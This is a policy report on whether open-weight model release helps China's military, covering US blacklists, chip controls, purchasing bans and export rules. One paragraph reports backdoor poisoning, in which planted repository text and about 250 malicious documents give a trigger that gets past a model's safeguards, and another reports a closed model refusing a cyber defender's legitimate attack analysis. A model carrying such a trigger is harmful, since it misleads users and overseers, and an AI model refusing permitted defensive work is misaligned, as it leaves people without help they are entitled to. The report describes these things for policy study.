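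Model weights are much easier to mobilise than drones. The state would not have to find factories, convert production lines or move stock, because one developer could copy the files onto a disk in an afternoon. A reluctant company might be slow to provide staff time or custom engineering, but its weights would work as well as a willing company's.

Beijing also has leverage that does not depend on these laws. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how it tightened its control over technology companies between 2020 and 2022. It halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and state bodies took board seats at some companies. Companies can still resist some demands. In 2023 Baidu and others persuaded regulators to soften a draft rule that would have required AI developers to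 guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs. But a private request from the army for one model would be much harder to resist than a public rule that threatened a whole industry's growth.

In most cases the state would not need to force anyone to supply models. iFlytek had installed its Spark model in courts and other judicial bodies before R1 existed, and Zhipu sells models that customers can run on their own machines. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Beijing already subsidises the purchase of licences for trained models.

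The second premise is therefore weak for Chinese models, and weaker the more power one thinks Beijing has over its companies. If the state can get Kimi K3 from Moonshot whenever it wants, publishing the weights gave the army little that it could not have had anyway.

### What a download saves

Open release still makes things easier for the state, mainly by saving time and avoiding contracts and negotiation. If twenty integrators each wanted to offer the army five families of closed models, they might need up to 100 agreements. A ministry could reduce that to five by buying licences for everyone, but someone would have to organise the purchase and decide who could use the models. Integrators can use open-weight models without any of these arrangements.

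Open release saves the most time at the start. A first licence might take six months to negotiate, but the contract could cover later versions. Police could also share licences where a province runs models centrally.

Small integrators gain more from open release than the state does. A developer that kept its weights closed could choose its partners, and would probably prefer a few large ones to a small company like 100 Trust. Open release lets the small company bid with the same model as a state conglomerate. The army then gets lower prices and more ideas, but without open release it could still have bought a system from the conglomerate.

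Open weights also let researchers experiment before anyone in authority has approved a budget. Six researchers could build ChatBIT without asking a developer for anything, and no official would have used emergency powers for a small chatbot project. Without open models, the PLA would probably run fewer experiments, though its most important programmes could still get what they needed.

Open release could also let the PLA use DeepSeek's or Alibaba's work at less risk to the companies' foreign business. A company that signs a contract with the PLA creates evidence that Washington could use to sanction it. If the army downloads the model instead, the developer can truthfully say that it made no sale, and it may not know who the user is. With closed weights, a developer would have to choose more openly between supplying the army and protecting its foreign business, although it could try to hide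 the contract behind an intermediary.

### Foreign models are different

Beijing cannot order Meta or OpenAI to hand over weights. If an American company publishes the weights of a model better than anything available in China, the PLA gains something it could otherwise get only through theft or a leak, or copy imperfectly through distillation.

Many Chinese developers at first built on Meta's open-weight Llama models and their architecture, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The ChatBIT team also used a Meta model, though Chinese alternatives existed by then. American open-weight models may therefore have helped the PLA more through the Chinese companies that learned from them than through ChatBIT.

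The advantage has since shrunk. Meinhardt and colleagues found that 22 open-weight releases from five Chinese developers placed above the best American one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on one popular ranking in December 2025. Rankings based on users' votes are a rough guide, but a military unit choosing an open model would have had little reason to pick an American one. A restriction on American releases would have hindered the PLA more in 2023 than in 2025. Such a restriction would matter again if an American company published its strongest model while Chinese developers were well behind.

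### What developers gain from their users

Open release can also help the army indirectly, by making the next Chinese models better. Luong's paper makes the strongest case for this. By the end of 2025, developers around the world had uploaded more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen to Hugging Face. Chinese companies also improve on each other's work, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into a Qwen model.

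Some of the results have obvious uses for the police. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small video-captioning tool that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's open models. A police force that wanted to search camera footage by description could start from such a tool.

The figure of 100,000 overstates the help, though, because the commission's count of derivatives includes compressed copies and combinations of existing models as well as new fine-tuned ones. Many add nothing that Alibaba could use in the next Qwen, and Alibaba has to find the ones that do. Developers elsewhere also learn from Chinese models. R1 helped to popularise activating only part of a large model at a time and having it reason in steps before it answers, both of which leading developers outside China now use as standard.

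Developers hope that people who try a free model will later pay for cloud computing or other services, but Meinhardt and colleagues say it is unclear how much money this will make. Large companies such as Airbnb can use the models without paying their developers. Alibaba is well placed to earn money this way because it sells cloud services, and Singapore's choice of Qwen for its national model may bring it customers in south-east Asia. DeepSeek has no cloud business of its own.

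Luong expects the larger gain to come from data. Factories are more likely to install AI when models are cheap. They then collect data from their machines, which improves the next models. One factory in Guangdong used AI to cut its repair rate by 20% and saved more than a million renminbi a year. Luong fears that this cycle will give China advantages that American chip controls would not prevent, because small industrial models need little computing power.

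Developers do not automatically receive data from people who run their open-weight models. A factory that runs Qwen on its own servers keeps its records unless it chooses to share them, and a company abroad has even less reason to share. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". Developers learn more from hosted services and from joint projects, such as DeepSeek's reported work with local governments. The effect on the army is even less direct, since better factory data would help a model inspect circuit boards but might do little for one that plans battles.

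Open release could still help the state more indirectly than directly. The state can obtain an existing model anyway, but it cannot order foreign programmers to improve Qwen for free. How much their work has improved Qwen is unknown.

### When the difference would matter

A better model makes a large difference only if the model was the main obstacle, and in many of the Chinese cases the main obstacle was something else. The ordnance academy's intelligence system needs secret data, police prediction produces too many false alarms, and almost nobody watched the videos attacking Sanae Takaichi. Waiting six months for a model would have changed little in any of these cases.

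Cyber operations could be an exception, because a model that finds and exploits software flaws can carry out much of an operation itself. A six-month delay in getting such a model could matter if defenders used the time to repair their systems. But the army's cyber units are among the users most likely to get early access to Chinese models by asking. Open release would make a greater difference to criminals and weaker states.

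If each new model is compared only with those already available, every step looks small, yet a long series of steps could give users abilities that nobody would have approved all at once. The comparison should also include what an army could do if developers had stopped publishing models a year or two earlier. For the PLA, the result of that comparison depends on whether Chinese companies would have refused to supply it. The cumulative effect could be substantial for its use of foreign models.

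### Who could prevent it

An American rule could stop Meta from publishing a model but could not stop Alibaba. It also could not recall Llama or R1, which users have copied many times. At most, Washington could keep future American models from the PLA, which would still have Chinese ones.

Beijing could stop Alibaba from releasing a model openly, but it would have no reason to deny the model to the PLA. A Chinese ban on open release would probably leave the PLA with access through contracts while foreign users lost theirs. It would hurt small integrators more than large ones and push the PLA back towards its traditional suppliers. Developers can also give trusted testers access before a wider release, though in China those testers might include the state.

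The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a future American model that is clearly ahead of its Chinese rivals. For Chinese models, no government both can and wants to keep them from the PLA.

### What restriction would cost

Open weights let outsiders test a model on their own computers, without the developer watching or changing it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has tested DeepSeek's models this way. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, it found that many leading models perform differently in independent tests than their developers report. Luong writes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, found DeepSeek's open models more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones. Companies need this information when deciding whether to use DeepSeek.

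Armies can learn from such tests as well. If the PLA builds a planning tool on V3, a foreign military can download V3, study its mistakes, including the over-aggressive target assignments that Chinese evaluators reported, and look for inputs that confuse it. The PLA may have fine-tuned its copy or added other software, so the weaknesses might not all carry over, but the foreign military would still start with much more than it could learn about a secret model. However, open weights reveal little about how a model is used. OpenAI exposed a police operation because one of the operators used a hosted model, and nobody could have learned of the operation from V3's weights.

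Cheap access benefits far more people than just the army and police. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, according to Luong, although the two scored the same on a combined index of benchmarks. Those prices are for hosted use, which a company with suitable hardware can avoid by running Kimi itself. Meinhardt and colleagues think cheap access matters most in low- and middle-income countries, where few organisations can afford to build advanced models.

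Researchers need open weights for work that a hosted service does not allow, such as changing a model's internal values or repeating an experiment on exactly the same version. Shanghai AI Lab adapted a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to control robots, which saved it the cost of training a language model first. This also illustrates the security concern, because an army could use the same method for a military robot.

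These benefits do not settle the fifth premise for every model, because a model that almost anyone could use to cause a disaster might still be worth restricting. But restricting a model only to weaken the PLA would deprive many users of it, and the PLA could probably still get it.

### The argument from CSET

McFaul and Bresnick assume that the PLA benefits from civilian progress in AI whether it buys technology from non-traditional vendors or adopts open models such as DeepSeek's. As far as they know, commercial companies rather than the Chinese government build the country's most capable models. They conclude that the United States should slow those companies by limiting their access to advanced chips, which would leave the PLA with weaker models to adopt.

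Chip controls avoid the main weakness in the argument for restricting release. If they prevent a model from being trained, the army can't get it, whether the developer would have published it or sold it. But they do wider harm, because slower progress would also affect every civilian user of Chinese AI. Luong's doubts about chip controls concern small industrial models, but they may also apply to routine military work. The controls could delay a stronger successor to R1, but a unit that needs only a translator or a records assistant could keep using the model it has.

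## American lists, chip controls and purchasing bans

In 2026 the US government blacklisted Chinese developers, limited their access to American chips and refused to buy products built on their models. It cannot order Alibaba to stop publishing Qwen, and blacklists and purchasing bans do not prevent the Chinese army from downloading the models. Chip controls could affect future models, but not those already published.

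### The Pentagon's list of military companies

The 1260H list takes its name from a section of the defence policy act for 2021, in which Congress told the Pentagon to name the "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), an alert from a law firm to its clients, sets out the legal test. A company must meet three conditions:

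1. It operates in the United States, directly or indirectly.
2. It provides commercial services, or manufactures, produces or exports goods.
3. It belongs to, answers to, acts for or has an affiliation with Chinese military, security or certain other government bodies, or the Pentagon has identified it as a "military-civil fusion" contributor to China's defence industry.

The third condition is very broad. *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the Pentagon said Alibaba helps China's defence industry because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees industrial policy. The Pentagon cited the same ministry in listing Baidu, the search and AI company. It said Unitree, the robot maker, "knowingly received assistance" from the government because officials had designated it an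 innovative small company. None of these reasons requires the army to have used a company's products, so the Pentagon did not need the tenders that name Qwen to list Alibaba.

The Pentagon first published the new list in February 2026, then immediately deleted it without explanation. The deleted version appeared to drop two large memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, but both are on the 8 June version, which has 188 entities, up from about 130. Besides Alibaba, Baidu and Unitree, the additions include BOE, which built its "Blue Whale" model from open Chinese models, and a Norinco subsidiary called the Chinese Academy of Ordnance Science. This is probably the same academy that patented an intelligence system based on ChatGLM, with its name translated differently.

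A listing used to do little more than harm a company's reputation. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies or any business they control. From 30 June 2027, the ban will also cover goods and services from other suppliers if they include a listed company's products. Components are exempt, so a contractor that sold the Pentagon an application built on Qwen might argue that the model was only a component. WilmerHale mentions separate restrictions on buying AI applications, which could defeat that argument.

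Companies on the 1260H list can still do business with everyone else in America. They could lose more if the Treasury put them on its list of companies whose shares Americans may not trade. The president must report to Congress within two years on whether any 1260H company qualifies for the Treasury's list, which matters to Alibaba because its shares trade in New York.

Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD all said the Pentagon had no basis for listing them. Baidu called the idea that it was a military company "entirely baseless", and BYD promised to use "all feasible administrative and legal means". In June several of the newly listed companies were considering lawsuits. Their prospects looked poor, because the Pentagon had so far defended its use of the list successfully and courts generally defer to it on such decisions.

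The list does not restrict the PLA, which can download Qwen whether or not the Pentagon buys from Alibaba. The threat of a listing could deter a developer from helping the army directly, but only if refusing to help would keep the developer off the list. Alibaba could turn away every military customer and still be listed for its affiliation with the ministry. Now that it is on the list, it also has less to lose by supplying the army.

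### Which model developers are on a list

The Commerce Department has its own blacklist, the Entity List. Anyone sending a listed company goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, which the department often refuses. Being listed does not stop a company from publishing a model or Americans from downloading it.

The main developers' positions in autumn 2026 were:

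| Developer | 1260H list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Since June 2026 | No |
| Baidu (Ernie) | Since June 2026 | No |
| Zhipu (GLM) | No | Since January 2025 |
| DeepSeek | No | No |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | No | No |
| MiniMax | No | No |

DeepSeek's absence from the list is surprising, since it appears in the army's tenders more often than any other developer. In December 2025 a group of House Republicans wrote to the Pentagon asking it to list DeepSeek and 16 other companies, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Unitree, one of the 16, is now on the list. The requirement that a listed company operate in the United States may be an obstacle. The Pentagon removed ten entities in June because they did not operate there, and a developer can reach American users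 through a download site without an office, a subsidiary or a paying customer in the country.

Zhipu is the best test of how the Entity List affects a developer of open-weight models. It has kept publishing models since it was listed. By autumn 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had identified Zhipu's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. Zhipu might have built a better model with unrestricted access to American chips, but nobody can say how much better. The listing did not stop it from releasing a strong model that the PLA can use.

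### The case for chip controls

McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing Chinese developers would leave the PLA with weaker models to adopt. Washington has some influence over those developers because DeepSeek and others trained many of their models on American-designed chips.

It is harder to tell how much a shortage of American chips would slow these companies, because they can smuggle chips, rent them abroad, buy Chinese ones or find ways to train models with less computing power.

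The argument also concerns chips that the army wants for itself. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, besides the one from the laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s. In July 2024 one unit requested 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, or 10,000 processor cores running for about six weeks. The supplier also had to be able to provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. In July 2025 another unit requested a server with H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, to run a simulation. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot tell from their documents how many American chips the army uses.

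Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagrees. He has said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, because of the security risk, and that China does not need them to build its military. He has a commercial interest in this argument, since Nvidia wants to sell to China. The tenders show that at least some army units want the chips anyway, though many others specify Chinese technology.

Huang's claim that the army does not need Nvidia's chips is better supported. A unit can run a large published model on one or two servers, using Chinese chips or older American ones. But this does not rebut McFaul and Bresnick's main point. Even an army that used no Nvidia chips would benefit if Alibaba trained the next Qwen on thousands of them.

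American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration made it possible for Nvidia to get licences to sell H200 chips to China. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so five can hold the weights of DeepSeek's R1, which would take nine H100s. Before Trump's May 2026 summit with Xi in Beijing, there were reports that the two governments might negotiate over chip restrictions. Congress was considering dozens of bills to tighten the controls but had passed none by late April.

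### Chinese chips and the shortage of computing power

Beijing has issued guidance meant to limit Chinese AI companies' use of foreign chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to using more Chinese chips to run their models, and Zhipu is reportedly training models on Huawei chips. Switching chips is easier for running a finished model than for training one, so DeepSeek's and Alibaba's commitments are weak evidence that they could train their next models without Nvidia chips.

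China has not yet replaced American chips. A report on chips and models by the House Select Committee on China found that China "still cannot manufacture frontier AI chips" at the scale, yield or sophistication it wants. The committee blames weak chipmaking equipment and says the shortfall leaves Chinese companies dependent on foreign cloud computing and behind in model capabilities. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders put the country about two years behind the United States in computing power.

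Cheung and Wang also found that this shortage of computing power is one reason Beijing supports open release. Open-weight models partly make up for the shortage and give Chinese chipmakers something to adapt their products to. Chip controls make it harder to train a strong Chinese model, but they may therefore also give the Chinese government more reason to want each one published.

### Closing the route through foreign data centres

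Chinese companies have been able to use the best American chips without importing them. They could rent computing time in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, send their training data over the internet and download the finished weights.

The Commerce Department moved against this in November 2026. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the new rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS (2026)). The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes two main changes:

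- Advanced chips need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, because of the risk that buyers will divert them. Qualifying American-owned customers are exempt.

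It is too early to measure the effect, but a hypothetical case shows how the rule could delay the army's access to better models. If Moonshot normally published a major model every six months, and losing access to foreign data centres doubled the gap to a year, it would publish two major models over two years instead of four. If each model brought a similar improvement, the army would then have a Kimi model about a year behind the one it would otherwise have had.

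That would affect the PLA's models more than any listing has, but only if Moonshot relies heavily on foreign data centres, loses access to them and cannot replace the lost capacity with Chinese chips. The department can still grant licences. The other developers would also have to slow down, because the army unit that asked for Kimi in May also asked for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax and could rely on whichever improved fastest.

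Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Training is the obvious chokepoint. An August article from CNAS (2026) calls on Washington to "go on offense" against Chinese developers because their models threaten America's national security and economy.

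### Penalties for distillation

Chinese developers can partly compensate for a lack of chips by training on the outputs of American models. In a memo published on 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused organisations, mainly Chinese ones, of doing this on an industrial scale through proxy accounts. It added that there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" built this way.

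The main penalty under discussion has been placement on the Entity List. In late summer there was speculation that the Commerce Department would add Chinese developers of open-weight models to the list for distillation. By mid-October it had not done so, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The House committees' November recommendations included a section on penalizing "illicit extraction."

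Others want the government to help American companies defend themselves. In testimony to Congress titled *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) called for common standards on distillation and for help from the national security agencies when companies ask for it. Anthropic has said that no company can solve the problem alone. In October it made its own models harder to copy by restricting users from editing the history of a conversation, which had been one way to extract a model's reasoning.

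The benefit of stopping distillation is uncertain because nobody knows how much Chinese developers depend on it. Mahmood points out that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones and argues that independent work would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap. But a steady gap could also come from a lasting chip shortage, or from Chinese researchers learning from each new American product and paper. Mahmood concedes that distillation's contribution is hard to estimate.

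Like chip controls, these penalties might make the next Kimi weaker, but they cannot remove copied abilities from a model that the army already has. Penalties on companies would also do little to stop military researchers from distilling American models themselves, because those researchers have no American business to lose.

### The federal order against DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026 the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published a Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July, that bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. The order tells agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove any they have, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order exempts their national security systems.

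The clause most relevant to open-weight models also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Without it, an agency could have avoided DeepSeek's own app and still bought an American product that ran on R1. But to comply, an agency has to know which model each product contains. Even the supplier may not know, especially if it started from a model that someone else had adapted and renamed.

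The order names only one developer, so an agency that removes DeepSeek could replace it with Qwen. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wants to close that gap. His No Adversarial AI Act would ban all AI models from foreign adversaries on federal systems, according to the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill when the ban on DeepSeek became public in October.

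Neither the order nor the bill would control what private companies use. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that American businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

### The House inquiry into American companies

Two House committees spent much of 2026 investigating those businesses. On 29 April Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere had reportedly built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. Airbnb had said publicly that it relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". The chairmen cited an estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads had risen from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later.

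In July the House committees wrote to DoorDash, the food delivery company. By then they were also asking whether American companies had a good alternative to Chinese models. In the letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledged that Chinese open-weight models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more room for customisation. The committees collected documents and internal test records from the three companies, and heard from federal agencies, American AI developers and academics.

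Their report came out on 20 November with 12 recommendations. The chairmen want an American programme to develop open-weight models. Developers would get access to federal computing power, and government agencies would be told to use the resulting models. The chairmen also propose an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product, and a standard for tracing where those models came from. They want officials to test Chinese models systematically, and would bar them from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

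The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which a congressional committee warned about in 2012. Small carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison works well for dependence but less well for spying, because Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen on infrastructure in the United States and has no need to send its customers' messages to Alibaba.

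A model could still contain a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Mahmood describes a Western researcher who planted manipulated text in public code repositories, hoping AI companies would train on it. DeepSeek did, and the researcher could then use the trigger to get past R1's safeguards. In another experiment, about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in a model with 13 billion parameters. American agencies and the PLA have equally good reason to be careful with R1, since the PLA downloads the same weights and a foreigner planted its trigger.

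### What a purchasing ban would do to the PLA

Purchasing bans are meant to reduce American dependence on Chinese models and the security risks of using them. The bans could affect the PLA only by leaving the developers with less money or making their next models worse.

The House inquiry suggests that a ban would cost Chinese developers little income, at least from companies that run the models themselves. Airbnb and DoorDash say they never paid a Chinese developer, so banning them from using Alibaba's models would cost Alibaba nothing in fees. Alibaba might lose some useful feedback, if the companies shared any.

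The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that in October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted AI models, were all Chinese. The developers earn money from some of this use, though other companies can host open-weight models and keep the fees. New licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the committees' report. If many American companies start to pay, a ban would cost Chinese developers more than it would now, but they would still have their home market and state support.

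Purchasing bans also do little to stop attackers from using Chinese models. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks' choice of AI supplier would not have protected them, and an American target's choice would not protect it from the PLA's cyber units.

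### Objections to a wider ban

The government has wide discretion over what it buys and can set conditions for its contractors, but a ban on private use would be much harder to defend. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who told CNBC that banning China's open models is "ultimately impossible" because the weights are free on the internet. He also said a ban could raise free-speech problems under the First Amendment.

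The free-speech objection is plausible, since publishing a model's weights resembles publishing a technical document or a computer program. But the government could reply that weights are a working part of a machine and express nothing. A similar argument weakens Meta's claim to copyright in Llama. A ban on using a model in a power station would probably be easier to defend than a ban on posting or reading the files.

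An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a ban on models that have failed government safety assessments would not be futile. It points out that most people get open-weight models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all companies the law can reach. A ban would push the models underground, and ordinary businesses would not seek them out there. This answers the practical objection well for American users, but not for the PLA, which can download Chinese models from sites in China.

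A wider ban would also take useful tools away from cyber defenders. After an intrusion in 2026, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model refused the request as a hacking attempt. The company then used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own servers, according to a Just Security article that favours regulation over a ban. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for more than a year by then, but the listing did not stop Hugging Face from using its model.

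In November the Trump administration was considering a milder measure that would make American companies publicly disclose when they use Chinese models. Reuters reported on 18 November, the day before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, that the aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

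## American rules on publishing model weights

An American developer may publish a model's weights even though the Chinese army can download them. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires the developer to ask permission first, and US export rules do not apply to files that anyone can download. A regulation that lasted from January 2025 to November 2026 controlled some unpublished weights, but it also exempted published ones, and officials never enforced it.

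### Why publication takes a model out of the export rules

The Commerce Department's export regulations cover most American goods, software and technology that are not purely military, but they do not cover published material. Software counts as published once its owner makes it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. The exclusion is older than language models and protects scientific papers and open-source programs.

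Zhipu is on the Entity List, so an American company that sent it unpublished weights without an export licence would break the law. If the company posted the same weights on Hugging Face, both Zhipu and the PLA could download them legally. A model licence like Meta's, which bans military use but lets people pass the files on, probably makes no difference.

A developer that sends weights only to approved applicants has not published them in this sense, so the export rules still apply, and it can have more legal duties than a developer that releases its weights openly.

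The department could narrow the exclusion by changing its own regulations, as it did in 1996 to keep encryption software under export control even after publication.

### The January 2025 rule and its exemption

In its last full week, the Biden administration issued the first export control written for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send anyone abroad the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. It made an exception for companies based in 18 friendly countries and territories. The rule put no new limits on foreign customers' use of these models over the internet.

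Officials worried mainly about theft. The bureau warned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", and listed advanced military and intelligence uses among the dangers. It also wanted time to study each generation of models before the weights spread.

Open-weight models needed no licence. The bureau described this as its general practice and cited a July 2024 study by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department. The study, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, compared the risks of open models with the risks that already existed without them. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

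The exemption also affected closed models. As the National Law Review explains, the rule did not control any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If someone published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the rule would no longer control exports of closed models trained with fewer. There is little point in restricting a closed model when an equally good one is publicly available.

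Companies could also build on open models without a licence, unless they added more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations of training or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If that model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, companies could have added up to 5 × 10^25.

The weakness was in measuring models by training effort. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses about 37 billion parameters for each. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to:

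6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is about a thirtieth of the rule's initial threshold. A Chinese company could therefore have published a very capable model without changing the threshold, and American companies would still have needed licences for closed models that were no better.

### How the rule ended

Commerce announced in May 2025, before anyone had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it, but the announcement did not repeal the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients that the original 2025 rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case over a violation.

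The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026, ending the uncertainty. The same regulation tightened controls on foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster confirms that it removed the category for model weights. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, lists other deletions, including the definition of "model weights" and a provision that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the department may still revise the regulation.

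The repeal removed an existing category that a later administration could have extended to published weights. It lifted no restrictions on American open-weight models, because the 2025 rule had never restricted them.

The Trump administration had already endorsed open release. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models and let developers choose between open and closed release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Washington sees geostrategic value in advanced open-weight models. They add that governments promoting open models have largely failed to address the risks.

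### What changed in 2026

The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it can restrict a model without a new law. According to Khawam, the department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person, even someone in the United States, access to two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide.

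It is unclear whether a similar directive could stop a company from publishing weights. The export rules cover weights until they are public, so the department could argue that posting them where foreigners can download them is an unlicensed export. The company could reply that posting them takes them out of the rules. An order issued after publication would be too late either way.

In July, administration officials suggested that they might restrict Chinese open models in response to distillation. Nvidia organised an open letter against broad limits on open models. Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed it, according to Lawfare. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign (Masnick 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). The positions partly follow commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people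 who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Tech Policy Press published a middle position that opposes a ban but would require developers of open models, like everyone else, to reduce foreseeable risks.

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that could affect publication:

- A bipartisan House draft from June would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
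- A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

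Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. The power to block a model would matter most before publication, because a shutdown order could remove a model from a company's servers and perhaps from American download sites, but could not remove a copy in Beijing.

Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill with the most specific public test for blocking a model's release. The government could block a release only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker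 than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and thinks it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now.

Very little of the documented PLA use would meet Anthropic's test, because a model that translates broadcasts or drafts reports could help a rival army for years without creating an imminent risk of mass injury. A model that lets attackers break into a power grid might meet the test, whether they are soldiers or criminals.

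### Five ways to release a model

| Option | Who decides | What they measure | What undoes it | Cost to researchers and small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | Developer | Nothing required | Nothing to undo | None |
| Release below a capability threshold | Regulator sets the line, testers apply it | Training effort or dangerous skills | A foreign model above the line, or later fine-tuning | Little below the line, no weights above it |
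| Delayed release | Developer or regulator | Time, or progress on defences | A leak or an equal foreign model during the wait | Older models, or fees for hosted ones |
| Access for vetted users | Developer or an approved body | Identity, purpose and security | A leak by one user, or a foreign model open to all | Applications, checks and refusals |
| Licence for publication | Regulator, with appeal to the courts | Expected harm from release | A foreign developer that needs no licence | Legal fees, delay and uncertainty |

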